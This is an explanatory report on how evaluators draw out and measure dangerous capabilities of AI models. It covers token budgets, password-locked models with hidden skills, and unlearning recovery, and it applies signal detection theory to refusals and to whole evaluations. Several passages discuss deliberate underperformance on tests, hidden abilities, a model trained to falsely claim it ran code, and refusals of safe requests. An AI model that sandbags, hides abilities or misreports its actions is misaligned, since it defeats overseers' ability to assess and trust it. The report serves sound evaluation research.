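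Low token caps affect long tasks the most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tokens grew as human time to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. The relationship varies a good deal between tasks, but it explains why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

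The Last Ones, which takes a human expert roughly 20 hours, is the clearest example. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million token cap that AISI uses for its shorter tasks, every model would have scored zero takeovers, including those that succeed in most of their longer attempts. Counting completed steps would have separated the models somewhat, but could not have shown that any of them could finish.

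The token cap also affects time horizons. For the best recent models, AISI estimates that the 80% horizon on hacking tasks is about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly guesswork, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, which makes progress look slower under a low cap. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. At that rate, a doubling time of four months at the small budget would become two and a half months at the large one.

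Evaluators also have to decide how to divide a budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting it among ten independent attempts helped a lot on medical and expert questions, but much less on mathematics and programming, where each attempt needs many steps. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would use as many tokens as one attempt with 100 million, but AISI's results suggest that none of the ten would succeed.

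Feedback during an attempt also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit more than one answer added 9 points without feedback on whether each answer was right, and 25 points with it. The larger gain depends on information from outside the model, so it is realistic only where an attacker could check results quickly, as in most hacking.

More computing power doesn't always improve results. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broad mix of agent tasks and found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. Extra parallel attempts were of limited use because the models often failed to pick the correct answer from their own attempts. But the study left out methods that compress the earlier part of a run, which AISI relied on for its longest attempts. The difference in tasks may also matter, since AISI saw the largest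 gains where agents could check their own work.

### Refusals and further training

Training a model to stop refusing doesn't have to teach it anything about hacking or biology, so if its score rises afterward, it almost certainly already had the skill. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the usual approach of prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies with harmful requests. A developer can use the same version to test many abilities.

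Scores with refusals in place are still useful, but they measure what an ordinary user could get from the released product, not what someone with the model's weights could get.

The other approach Redwood Research describes is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. This is the hardest of the methods to interpret, because training can both reveal existing ability and teach new ability. If a model fails a hacking test, trains on 10,000 solved examples and then passes, the final score doesn't show which of the two happened.

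### Telling hidden ability from new ability

To try to tell whether training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one, researchers measure how much training the model needed. A model that already has the ability should need only a little, far less than one that lacks it.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on their password-locked models, which they knew had the ability. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tasks included programming, mathematics, finding errors in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained the models on good answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

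Training on one branch of mathematics also restored the models' performance on the others. Even when the researchers used different passwords for different subjects, unlocking one subject often unlocked the rest.

Poor examples were much less effective. When the researchers trained the models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, they outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their true level, however many examples were used. This is a problem for testing very capable models, because perhaps no person or earlier model can write good enough examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

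Evaluators who can't write good answers may still be able to recognize them. They can then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers without showing it any. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but less of it in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it seldom produced a correct answer to reward.

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had trained the models to do the tasks well before hiding the ability, so it may have been unusually easy to recover. In a small-scale test, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later. A model may also underperform on purpose, and checks on response patterns catch only some of these cases.

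Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model has the ability, so evaluators need a standard for what counts as a small amount of training. One option is to compare the model with a control that never had the ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used this comparison on models that had apparently lost the ability to predict stories with a twist. These models relearned it from far fewer examples than a control model needed, which suggests that the earlier training had hidden the ability without deleting it.

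Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to rule out new learning. They studied "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They took facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others that nobody could work out from the first group. Any improvement on the second group had to come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They then calculated

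recovery rate = accuracy of the "unlearned" model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested, but this rate isn't adjusted for guessing. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that scores 57% has a recovery rate of 88%. A model that knows nothing and guesses would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%.

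The method works well for isolated facts but less well for skills. Learning to exploit one software flaw can help a model exploit another, so success on new flaws after training doesn't prove that the model had the skill before training.

Donoway and colleagues offer a more general measure, which they call *excess description length*. It adds up how badly the model predicts each training answer just before learning from it, and subtracts what the fully trained model would score on the same number of new answers:

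EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓ is the log score on each training answer in turn, and *L* is the trained model's average log score on test answers. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

Suppose two models start with a log score of 4 bits per answer, train on 100 answers and end at 0.5 bits. The first drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its excess description length is 3.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, averaging 2.25 bits, so its excess description length is 175 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model apparently needed only a little elicitation, while the second had to learn the ability.

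*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Drawing out existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how many of a model's parameters training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

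A small excess description length does not by itself prove hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues show that training on random answers also gives a value near zero, because the model learns nothing that carries over to new questions. A newly learned skill also adds little to the total if it matters for only a few inputs. Evaluators should therefore check that performance rose substantially on the tasks they care about. Some of the early improvement may just come from learning the answer format.

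Limiting which parameters can change during finetuning may also help find hidden behavior. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained the model Qwen3.6 to claim falsely that it had run code, which it was already known to do in rare situations. Training 5% of the trainable parameters brought the behavior to 64% of the level reached by training all of them. For two behaviors the model had never shown, recommending hard drugs and lashing out at the user, the figure was zero. But the model was already capable of all three behaviors and differed only in how often it showed them, so the result may not carry over to skills such as hacking.

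*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data. The resulting models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions on the topic, and they resisted later attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would probably recover the knowledge quickly from a model that had only learned to hide it.

How much the distinction between hidden and newly taught ability matters depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can only send prompts to a model can't fine-tune it, so abilities that appear only after fine-tuning may be out of reach. Someone who has the weights can bring out hidden ability with a handful of examples. Teaching a new ability takes more data and expertise, but a well-funded group may have both.

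### Deciding which failures count

Evaluators can't try every possible improvement, so they need a rule for handling the failures that remain. METR designed its guidelines to estimate what an attacker could reach with moderate effort, without making evaluators do all that work themselves. Evaluators improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, run it on separate test tasks, and sort the failures into three groups.

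| Type of failure | Example | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and run again, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it during practice, then count it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it during practice and accept any later failures |

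How evaluators handle spurious failures can matter as much as the choice of scoring method. Suppose a model passes six of 20 tasks, and five of its failures are spurious. Counting those five as successes raises its score from 30% to 55%. If the evaluators instead rerun the five tasks and the model passes two, its score is 40%. Counting the failures as successes takes less work and reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model, but it may credit the model with tasks it can't do.

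METR wants evaluators to explain every failed run in writing, so that an outsider can check their sorting of the failures against the transcripts. It also wants them to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether it finds the hidden ability. METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

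### What published papers disclose

Readers can judge an elicitation gap only if they know how the evaluators ran the model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that tested language models, mostly in medicine and other applied fields. They extracted the details with a language model and could obtain the full text of about a quarter of the papers.

| Detail | Share of full-text papers that disclose it |
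|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on (models that can reason) | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools (models that can use them) | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Disclosure is improving slowly. Only 0.6% of the papers from 2023 reported every relevant setting, compared with 3% of those from 2026. The median paper also tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly a full generation. That figure depends on estimated test dates, and the gap was only 3.52 points among papers that gave the date. Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

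Gringras and Salahshoor use a programming benchmark to illustrate how weaknesses in a set-up can compound. They start with a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and apply nine downgrades, including an older model, less reasoning, simpler scaffolding and fewer tools, which lower the estimated score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps were measured directly on that benchmark, and those three also involve a change of model, so the total is only an illustration. Small losses can still compound into a large one, since nine independent settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance would together preserve only 39%.

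The audit didn't examine the tests that developers and government institutes run for dangerous capabilities, which may be better documented. It mainly suggests that readers of those tests can learn little from a low score without knowing the settings used to produce it. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors and want journals and funders to require such disclosure.

### How much effort is enough

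Evaluators could give every model the same fixed budget, match the budget to a specified attacker's resources, or keep increasing their effort until scores level off. Each choice has different drawbacks.

| | Fixed budget | Matched to an attacker | Until scores level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low and predictable | Low for an amateur, very high for a state | High and hard to predict |
| Comparability | Good between models | Good only for the same assumed attacker | Poor unless evaluators publish the whole curve |
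| Main cause of misses | Long tasks run out of budget | The real attacker has more money or skill than assumed | Scores level off because of a weak set-up |
| Main cause of false alarms | The budget exceeds what attackers can afford | The assumed attacker is unrealistically strong | Success costs more than anyone would pay |

A fixed budget is best for tracking trends. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap partly so that results stay comparable over time, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Using such a score to argue that a model is safe is a problem, because the cap may have caused the failures. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets across a wide range of budget sizes.

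Evaluators can answer the question a release decision depends on by matching the budget to an attacker's, provided they choose the right attacker. Money may not be the main obstacle in hacking tests. At AISI's 50-million-token cap, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at that average, which an institute and many criminals could afford. Imitating a state's expertise, custom tools and private training data is much harder.

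AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget per attempt at which each success costs least. Suppose attempts succeed 1% of the time at $2 each, 20% at $10 and 30% at $50. The cost per success is then $200, $50 and about $167, respectively. An attacker with many possible targets would choose the $10 attempts. But an evaluator who stopped at $10 would underestimate the threat to a single valuable target, where an attacker may get only one attempt and would pay $50 for the better odds.

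Testing until scores level off should miss the least ability, but pass/fail scoring can make this rule fail badly. On The Last Ones, the takeover rate is zero at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, which looks like a plateau, and an evaluator who stopped there would miss every takeover. A count of completed steps would probably still be rising, which would be a reason to keep testing. Finer scoring can therefore help evaluators decide when to continue, even though it can't reveal ability that a test never drew out.

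A genuine plateau can also have more than one cause. On The Last Ones, the average number of completed steps levelled off for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. On other tests, a curve may flatten because the scaffold is poor, and it would rise again with a better one. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra computing power no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

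For a release decision, the most defensible approach is probably to test at a large budget, publish the whole curve, and read the result at the budget of the strongest attacker the developer needs to worry about. The same curve can also be used for comparisons at a fixed budget, and it stays useful as prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an attacker who could afford 5 million per attempt can afford 50 million, and evaluators can look up the new success rate without running the model again.

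## Signal detection theory, missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose a new prompt raises the share of software flaws that a model finds from 50% to 84%. The prompt may have drawn out more skill, or it may only have made the model more likely to call any code vulnerable, flawed or not. A count of flaws found can't tell these explanations apart, since a model that calls every piece of code vulnerable finds all the flaws.

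Signal detection theory separates how well an observer tells two cases apart from how readily the observer says yes. Researchers developed it to study perception, and Green and Swets (1966) wrote the classic account. AI evaluators can use it to compare models on yes/no tasks. They can also treat an entire evaluation as a detector that will miss some dangerous models and raise false alarms about some safe ones.

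### Separating ability from caution

A yes/no decision has four possible outcomes, which *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, defines in general terms. For a model that checks code, they are:

| | Model answers "vulnerable" | Model answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Code is vulnerable | Hit | Miss |
| Code is safe | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of vulnerable code that the model flags. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of safe code that it flags.

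The theory assumes that each piece of code gives the model a certain amount of evidence of a flaw. The evidence from safe code forms one bell curve, and the evidence from vulnerable code forms another, centered on a higher value. The model answers "vulnerable" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the *decision criterion*. *Sensitivity*, or *d′*, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If the curves are equally wide,

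*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The second number, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive *c* means the model is biased against answering "vulnerable", and a negative *c* means it is biased towards that answer.

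| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Model B | 84% | 15% | 2.03 | 0.02 |

Model B finds many more flaws, but the two models are equally good at telling vulnerable code from safe code. If someone got Model A to flag code more readily, it should find about as many flaws as Model B, with about as many false alarms. An evaluator who counts only the flaws found would miss this latent competence, even though the test results already contain evidence of it.

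A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows every combination of hit rate and false-alarm rate that an observer can reach by moving the cut-off. When a model's *d′* is 2, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a hit rate of 37%, 16% gives 84%, and 50% gives 98%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable item gives more evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.92 for a *d′* of 2.

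A model's caution in flagging code still matters to its users. Given 1,000 functions (short units of code), 100 of them vulnerable, Model A would flag 68, of which 50 are vulnerable. Model B would flag 219, of which 84 are vulnerable. An attacker who has to check each result by hand might prefer Model A's list, while one who can test results automatically would prefer Model B's.

### Caution in published results

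In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested models on pairs of functions, one with a flaw and the other the same function after a programmer had fixed it. The table covers five models on the same 1,000 pairs, with rates and *d′* calculated from the published counts. F1 is a common score that combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

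| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | *d′* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 57% | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 73% | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51% | 45% | 0.2 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 found many more of the flaws than Opus 4.8, but it also flagged most of the fixed functions, so its *d′* was only slightly higher. Its F1 was 0.67, the same score a program would get by flagging every function. Across six benchmarks and seven models, F1 correlated at 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair, but at only 0.16 with how often it judged both correctly.

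These low values of *d′* don't show that the models are poor at hacking. The two functions in a pair can be nearly identical, and some flaws are visible only in the code that calls the function. An agent in a hacking test can also run the program and see whether an attack works.

Cichoń and Dmitruk found signs of ability that the models' answers didn't show. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it typically ranked the vulnerable function above the fixed one in 78% of pairs of similar length. On the same kind of comparison, the written verdicts of six models scored between 50% (chance) and 57%. But the classifier dropped to about 55% when the fix removed code instead of adding it, so it may mostly have learned to recognize the kind of code programmers add in a fix.

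A less invasive method is to look at how strongly a model prefers one answer to the other. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this in a test of whether models could tell AI-written texts from human ones, using

*d′* = √2 × *z*(AUC)

The method works even if a model nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model calls every function safe, but typically gives "vulnerable" a probability of 20% when the function has a flaw and 5% when it doesn't. Its verdicts contain no hits and no false alarms, but its probabilities show that it can tell flawed functions from safe ones. As with proper scoring rules, evaluators need access to the probabilities.

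Instructions and context can change how readily a model flags a problem without making it better at telling real problems from harmless cases. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code fixed and changed only the surrounding information, such as who had supposedly written it. These changes made eight models either more or less willing to flag the code, and hits and false alarms rose or fell together by nearly equal amounts.

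Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern in refusals. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. After allowing for other factors, the type of prompt explained 29% of the variation in *c* but only 8% of the variation in *d′*.

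Prompts that told models to refuse unsafe requests produced an average *c* of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that told them to answer directly. The difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. So if a developer reports only that a model now refuses more unsafe requests, readers can't tell whether the model has become better at recognizing them. The evidence is weaker for the three most advanced models, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on only about 30 requests each.

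### Which evaluations have a yes/no form

Evaluators can calculate *d′* only if a test includes both kinds of case. Tests of spotting flaws in code, refusing harmful requests and checking laboratory protocols for errors can all include both. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same approach to decisions about when to act, where a hit is acting when the model should and a false alarm is acting when it shouldn't. Some existing tests would need extra items. For example, if every function in a test is vulnerable, evaluators must add safe ones to measure false alarms.

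Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tests of how well people check AI-assisted work in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. Scoring candidates only on the errors they correct rewards suspicion, so their tests include true but surprising statements alongside the false ones.

Most hacking tests don't have this form. An agent that must capture a hidden flag can't succeed just by answering yes more often, and the task has no safe version on which to count false alarms. Evaluators could add systems with no known way in and record how often the agent claims to have broken into them. That would be a useful measure of how reliable the agent's reports are, but not of its skill at breaking in.

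Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem of caution, because the model has to choose one of the options. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) converted accuracy on four-option questions directly into *d′*, so scores of 80.4%, 94.5% and 97.5% became 1.91, 2.85 and 3.31. But sensitivity measured from the same models' confidence in answers they had written themselves was 1.9 units lower on average. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare values of *d′* from different types of test.

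The simple formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli tested this on three small models by converting their hit rates and false alarm rates with *z*, then measuring the slope of the first against the second. Equal widths would give a slope of 1, but the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

With a slope of 0.6, for example, a strict cut-off might give 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms, for a *d′* of 2.0. A more lenient cut-off on the same curves would give 88% hits and 50% false alarms, for a *d′* of 1.2. The model would seem less able, although it had only become less cautious. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by measuring several points on the ROC curve.

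Raising the temperature, which makes outputs more random, is an imperfect way to find those points. In Cacioli's tests, it changed both *c* and the AUC because the model often wrote a different answer.

Another problem is that small tests can produce a rate of 0% or 100%, for which *z* is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items, so ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

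### Choosing a cut-off for a whole evaluation

An evaluation can also end in a yes/no verdict, where evaluators either flag a model as dangerous or clear it. Flagging a dangerous model is a hit, clearing one is a miss, and flagging a safe model is a false alarm. The evaluation's *d′* measures how far apart the scores of safe and dangerous models are.

The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of looking out of the window to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. Cycling on a rainy day is a miss, and driving on a dry day is a false alarm. The more someone hates getting wet, the fewer clouds it should take to make them drive.

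To derive the cut-off, let π be the probability, before testing, that a model is dangerous. Let *C*ₘ be the cost of a miss and *C*ᶠ the cost of a false alarm, each compared with making the right decision. Suppose a model gets the score *x*, and let *D*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) be how likely that score is for dangerous and safe models. Clearing the model has an expected cost proportional to π*D*(*x*)*C*ₘ, while flagging it has one proportional to (1 − π)*S*(*x*)*C*ᶠ. Evaluators should therefore flag the model when

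*D*(*x*) / *S*(*x*) ≥ β, where β = (1 − π)*C*ᶠ / (π*C*ₘ)

If the scores form two equally wide bell curves, with safe models centered on 0 and dangerous ones on *d′*, the best cut-off is

*x*\* = *d′*/2 + (ln β)/*d′*

Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and *d′* is 2. Then β is 0.9/(0.1 × 50), or 0.18, and the best cut-off is about 0.14, compared with 1 for the neutral cut-off halfway between the two curves. The table shows the average results for 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and counts each false alarm as one unit of loss.

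| | Neutral cut-off | Cost-based cut-off | Flag every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models caught | 84% | 97% | 100% |
| Share of safe models flagged | 16% | 44% | 100% |
| Dangerous models missed | 15.9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Safe models flagged | 143 | 399 | 900 |
| Total cost | about 940 | about 560 | 900 |

With errors weighted this way, the neutral cut-off is slightly worse than skipping the test and treating every model as dangerous. It is the best choice only if a miss is exactly nine times as bad as a false alarm, because safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones.

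With the cut-off that weighs missed dangers against false alarms, only about one in five flagged models is dangerous. A flag is therefore a reason for stronger safeguards or closer testing, but weak evidence that the model is dangerous. After several false alarms, a developer might start to dismiss the flags, even though a sensible cut-off is expected to produce false alarms.

Different assumptions can change the answer a great deal:

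| *d′* | Share of models that are dangerous | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 50 | 97% | 44% |
| 2 | 10% | 500 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 1% | 50 | 74% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 50 | 99% | 89% |
| 3 | 10% | 50 | 98% | 18% |

Moving the cut-off only trades misses for false alarms. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) shows the same trade-off in factories. As bad approvals become more costly relative to wrongful rejections, its approval rule accepts fewer substandard processes but rejects more good ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, evaluators need a higher *d′*, which might come from better elicitation or scoring methods that preserve more information. Raising *d′* from 2 to 3 cuts the share of safe models flagged from 44% to 18% and catches slightly more of the dangerous ones.

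If false alarms are worse than misses, the cut-off should be stricter. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) considers a blood test for a disease that 10% of people have, where a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. It recommends calling the result positive only when the reading is at least 27 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it. This reduces the expected loss by about 63% compared with a standard cut-off that ignores prevalence and how bad each error is.

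No one can tell from a test result how much harm a miss would do. A false alarm may delay a useful product by a few months, while a miss could contribute to a disaster, and people will disagree about the ratio of the two harms. Stating the ratio at least makes that disagreement visible. A developer that uses the neutral cut-off also assumes a ratio, perhaps without noticing.

### Test coverage and investment

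The cost-based cut-off treats each model separately, but evaluators usually watch abilities rise over a series of models. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes mathematically how soon evaluators would notice that an ability has crossed a threshold.

The model places danger on a single scale and assumes that evaluators can order their tests along it. Evaluators take the highest level that any test reveals as their estimate of how dangerous an AI system is. An AI system always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms. At each level below it, the tests have a certain *sensitivity*, *r*, which is the rate at which they reveal danger of that level. This is a different quantity from *d′*. If the true level is *y* and the threshold is *y*\*, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is

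1 − e^(−*A*)

where *A* is the total sensitivity between *y*\* and *y*. If *r* is constant, *A* is *r*(*y* − *y*\*). With an *r* of 2, evaluators have an 86% chance of having noticed once AI systems are one unit past the threshold. With an *r* of 0.5, the chance is 39%.

Bova and colleagues ran simulations in which danger rose by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. In the second row of the table, evaluators have few tests for the most severe dangers, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The delays include only the cases in which evaluators notice that danger has crossed the threshold.

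| Coverage | Strong tests (*r* about 2) | Weak tests (*r* about 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Crossing almost never missed, average delay 0.5 steps | Missed just under 10% of the time, average delay 1.5 steps |
| Drops to 0.1 above level 6 | Missed about 10% of the time, average delay just under 0.5 steps | Missed 40% of the time, average delay 1.27 steps |

Even weak tests usually reveal eventually that the danger threshold has been crossed, as long as they extend well beyond it. If the threshold lies above the point where testing drops off, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, however good their easier tests are. If they test only above the threshold, they would probably notice the crossing but would not see danger building up beforehand.

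Another simulation shows how competition could weaken the tests. Developers invest heavily in new tests at first, then cut back as the pressure to release models quickly grows. The early investment makes estimates of danger more accurate for a while, but AI systems eventually outgrow those tests. Just past the threshold, estimates fall far below the actual danger, and evaluators will probably never detect that the threshold was crossed. Bova and colleagues consider this pattern especially dangerous because the early accuracy could convince people that they understand the risks.

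One recommendation is to split a limited budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators fund only tests near the current level, each underestimate makes them aim the next tests too low, and the errors accumulate. Starting late also leaves evaluators with less time to build tests and less information about how fast danger is rising.

The simulations' numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of no false alarms makes extra tests look better than they are. Suppose evaluators run 20 independent tests, each with a 2% chance of wrongly suggesting that a safe model is dangerous. If they rely on the most alarming result, as they do in the simulations, they will raise a false alarm about a third of the time. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real tests can produce false alarms, and that the rate at which tests miss dangers may change as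 models improve. They could not work out the sensitivity of any real evaluation.

### Accurate detection without advance warning

A detector can distinguish failures from normal responses almost perfectly and still raise the alarm too late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* with monitors that track a language model as it writes. They studied responses that get stuck in a repetitive loop until they reach the length limit. This failure isn't a dangerous capability, but it has a clear starting point, so the researchers could check whether each alarm came before or after the loop began.

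Each monitor was set to raise false alarms on at most 5% of healthy responses in one dataset, then tested on another. The table shows four monitors on Apertus, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. The probes are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity.

| Monitor | AUC | First alarm came before the loop | Median timing of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response reached the length limit | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the loop began |
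| Repeated phrases | 0.997 | 14% | 187 tokens after |
| Basic probe | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Probe with extra training | 0.998 | 72% | 232 tokens before |

The length rule scores almost perfectly because every loop runs to the limit and few healthy responses do. But it gives no early warning, because a looping response reaches the limit only after the loop has filled the rest of it. The AUC compares the highest scores of different responses, so it ignores when the monitor reached those scores. The probes' advantage also varied by model. On Mistral, another open model, their AUC was above 0.99, but only 26% to 39% of their first alarms came before the loop.

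A test of full attacks can have the same weakness as the length rule. In the earlier series of four models, the chance of completing a 20-step attack rose from 0.08% to 47%. Suppose people agree that a model is dangerous above 40%. With enough attempts, evaluators can use the completion rate to classify all four models correctly, but they will flag a model only once a dangerous one already exists. If they instead flagged a model once it succeeded at 85% of individual steps, the first flag would come two models earlier.

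Those two early flags are false alarms if the score is meant to show whether a model is dangerous now, but they are what evaluators want if it is meant to warn of later danger. Evaluators should therefore decide which purpose a score serves before they measure its accuracy. A warning score also needs a record of how long before the crossing each flag came. De Negri and colleagues could build such a record because they had ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts for every model, including hundreds that ended in loops. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities lack comparable data because nobody has hundreds of dangerous AI models.

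### Too few dangerous models

To estimate a hit rate, evaluators need models they know are dangerous. False alarm rates are easier to estimate because many models have been widely used without any known catastrophe, although this doesn't prove they are all safe.

Suppose evaluators have three models that are certainly dangerous, and their test flags all three. At 95% confidence, the true hit rate could still be as low as 37%. If the false alarm rate is 16%, *d′* could then be as low as about 0.7. To show with the same confidence that the hit rate is at least 97%, the test would have to flag 99 dangerous models in a row.

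Evaluators may also fail to notice that they are wrong about *d′*. Suppose they assume that it is 2 and choose the cost-based cut-off, which should catch 97% of dangerous models and flag 44% of safe ones. If *d′* is really 1, the cut-off catches only 80% of dangerous models. It still flags 44% of safe ones, so tests on safe models would not reveal the error. To catch 97% of dangerous models if *d′* is 1, evaluators would have to flag 80% of safe ones.

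Deciding which models count as dangerous is difficult too. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold partly because of the model's evaluation results, so counting Astra as a hit for those same evaluations would be circular. Evidence from real attacks would be independent, but evaluators want to identify dangerous models before attacks happen.

Older models can serve as a partial substitute. Evaluators could choose a lower level of ability that some of these models have clearly reached, and check whether a cheaper or earlier test would have identified those models. For example, if the ability is taking over The Last Ones, a test that counts only takeovers under AISI's 2.5-million-token cap has a hit rate of zero. This check can expose a bad test, but a good result is less reassuring, because a test that catches every model at a modest level of ability may miss some at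 a higher level, especially if newer models are better at recognizing tests and deliberately underperforming.

Evaluators can also create models with a known hidden ability, for example by locking it behind a password. METR has suggested trying out an elicitation procedure on one such model. Evaluators could extend this to dozens of locked models, mixed with others that lack the ability, and have testers who don't know the passwords try to identify the locked ones. This would give both a hit rate and a false alarm rate. It is probably the most direct way to measure how often poor elicitation causes a miss, although the hit rate may be too high if password-locked abilities are easier to elicit than those hidden by other causes. Dozens of copies of one model are also much less informative than dozens of different models, because a method that works on one copy will probably work on most of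 the others.

Asking a strong model to act like a weak one is less reliable. When Peh and colleagues used an AI to play careless job candidates, it mostly did careful work anyway. They learned more by planting a specific fault in good work. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be to train one skill out of a capable model, check that the skill is gone, and see how the score changes.

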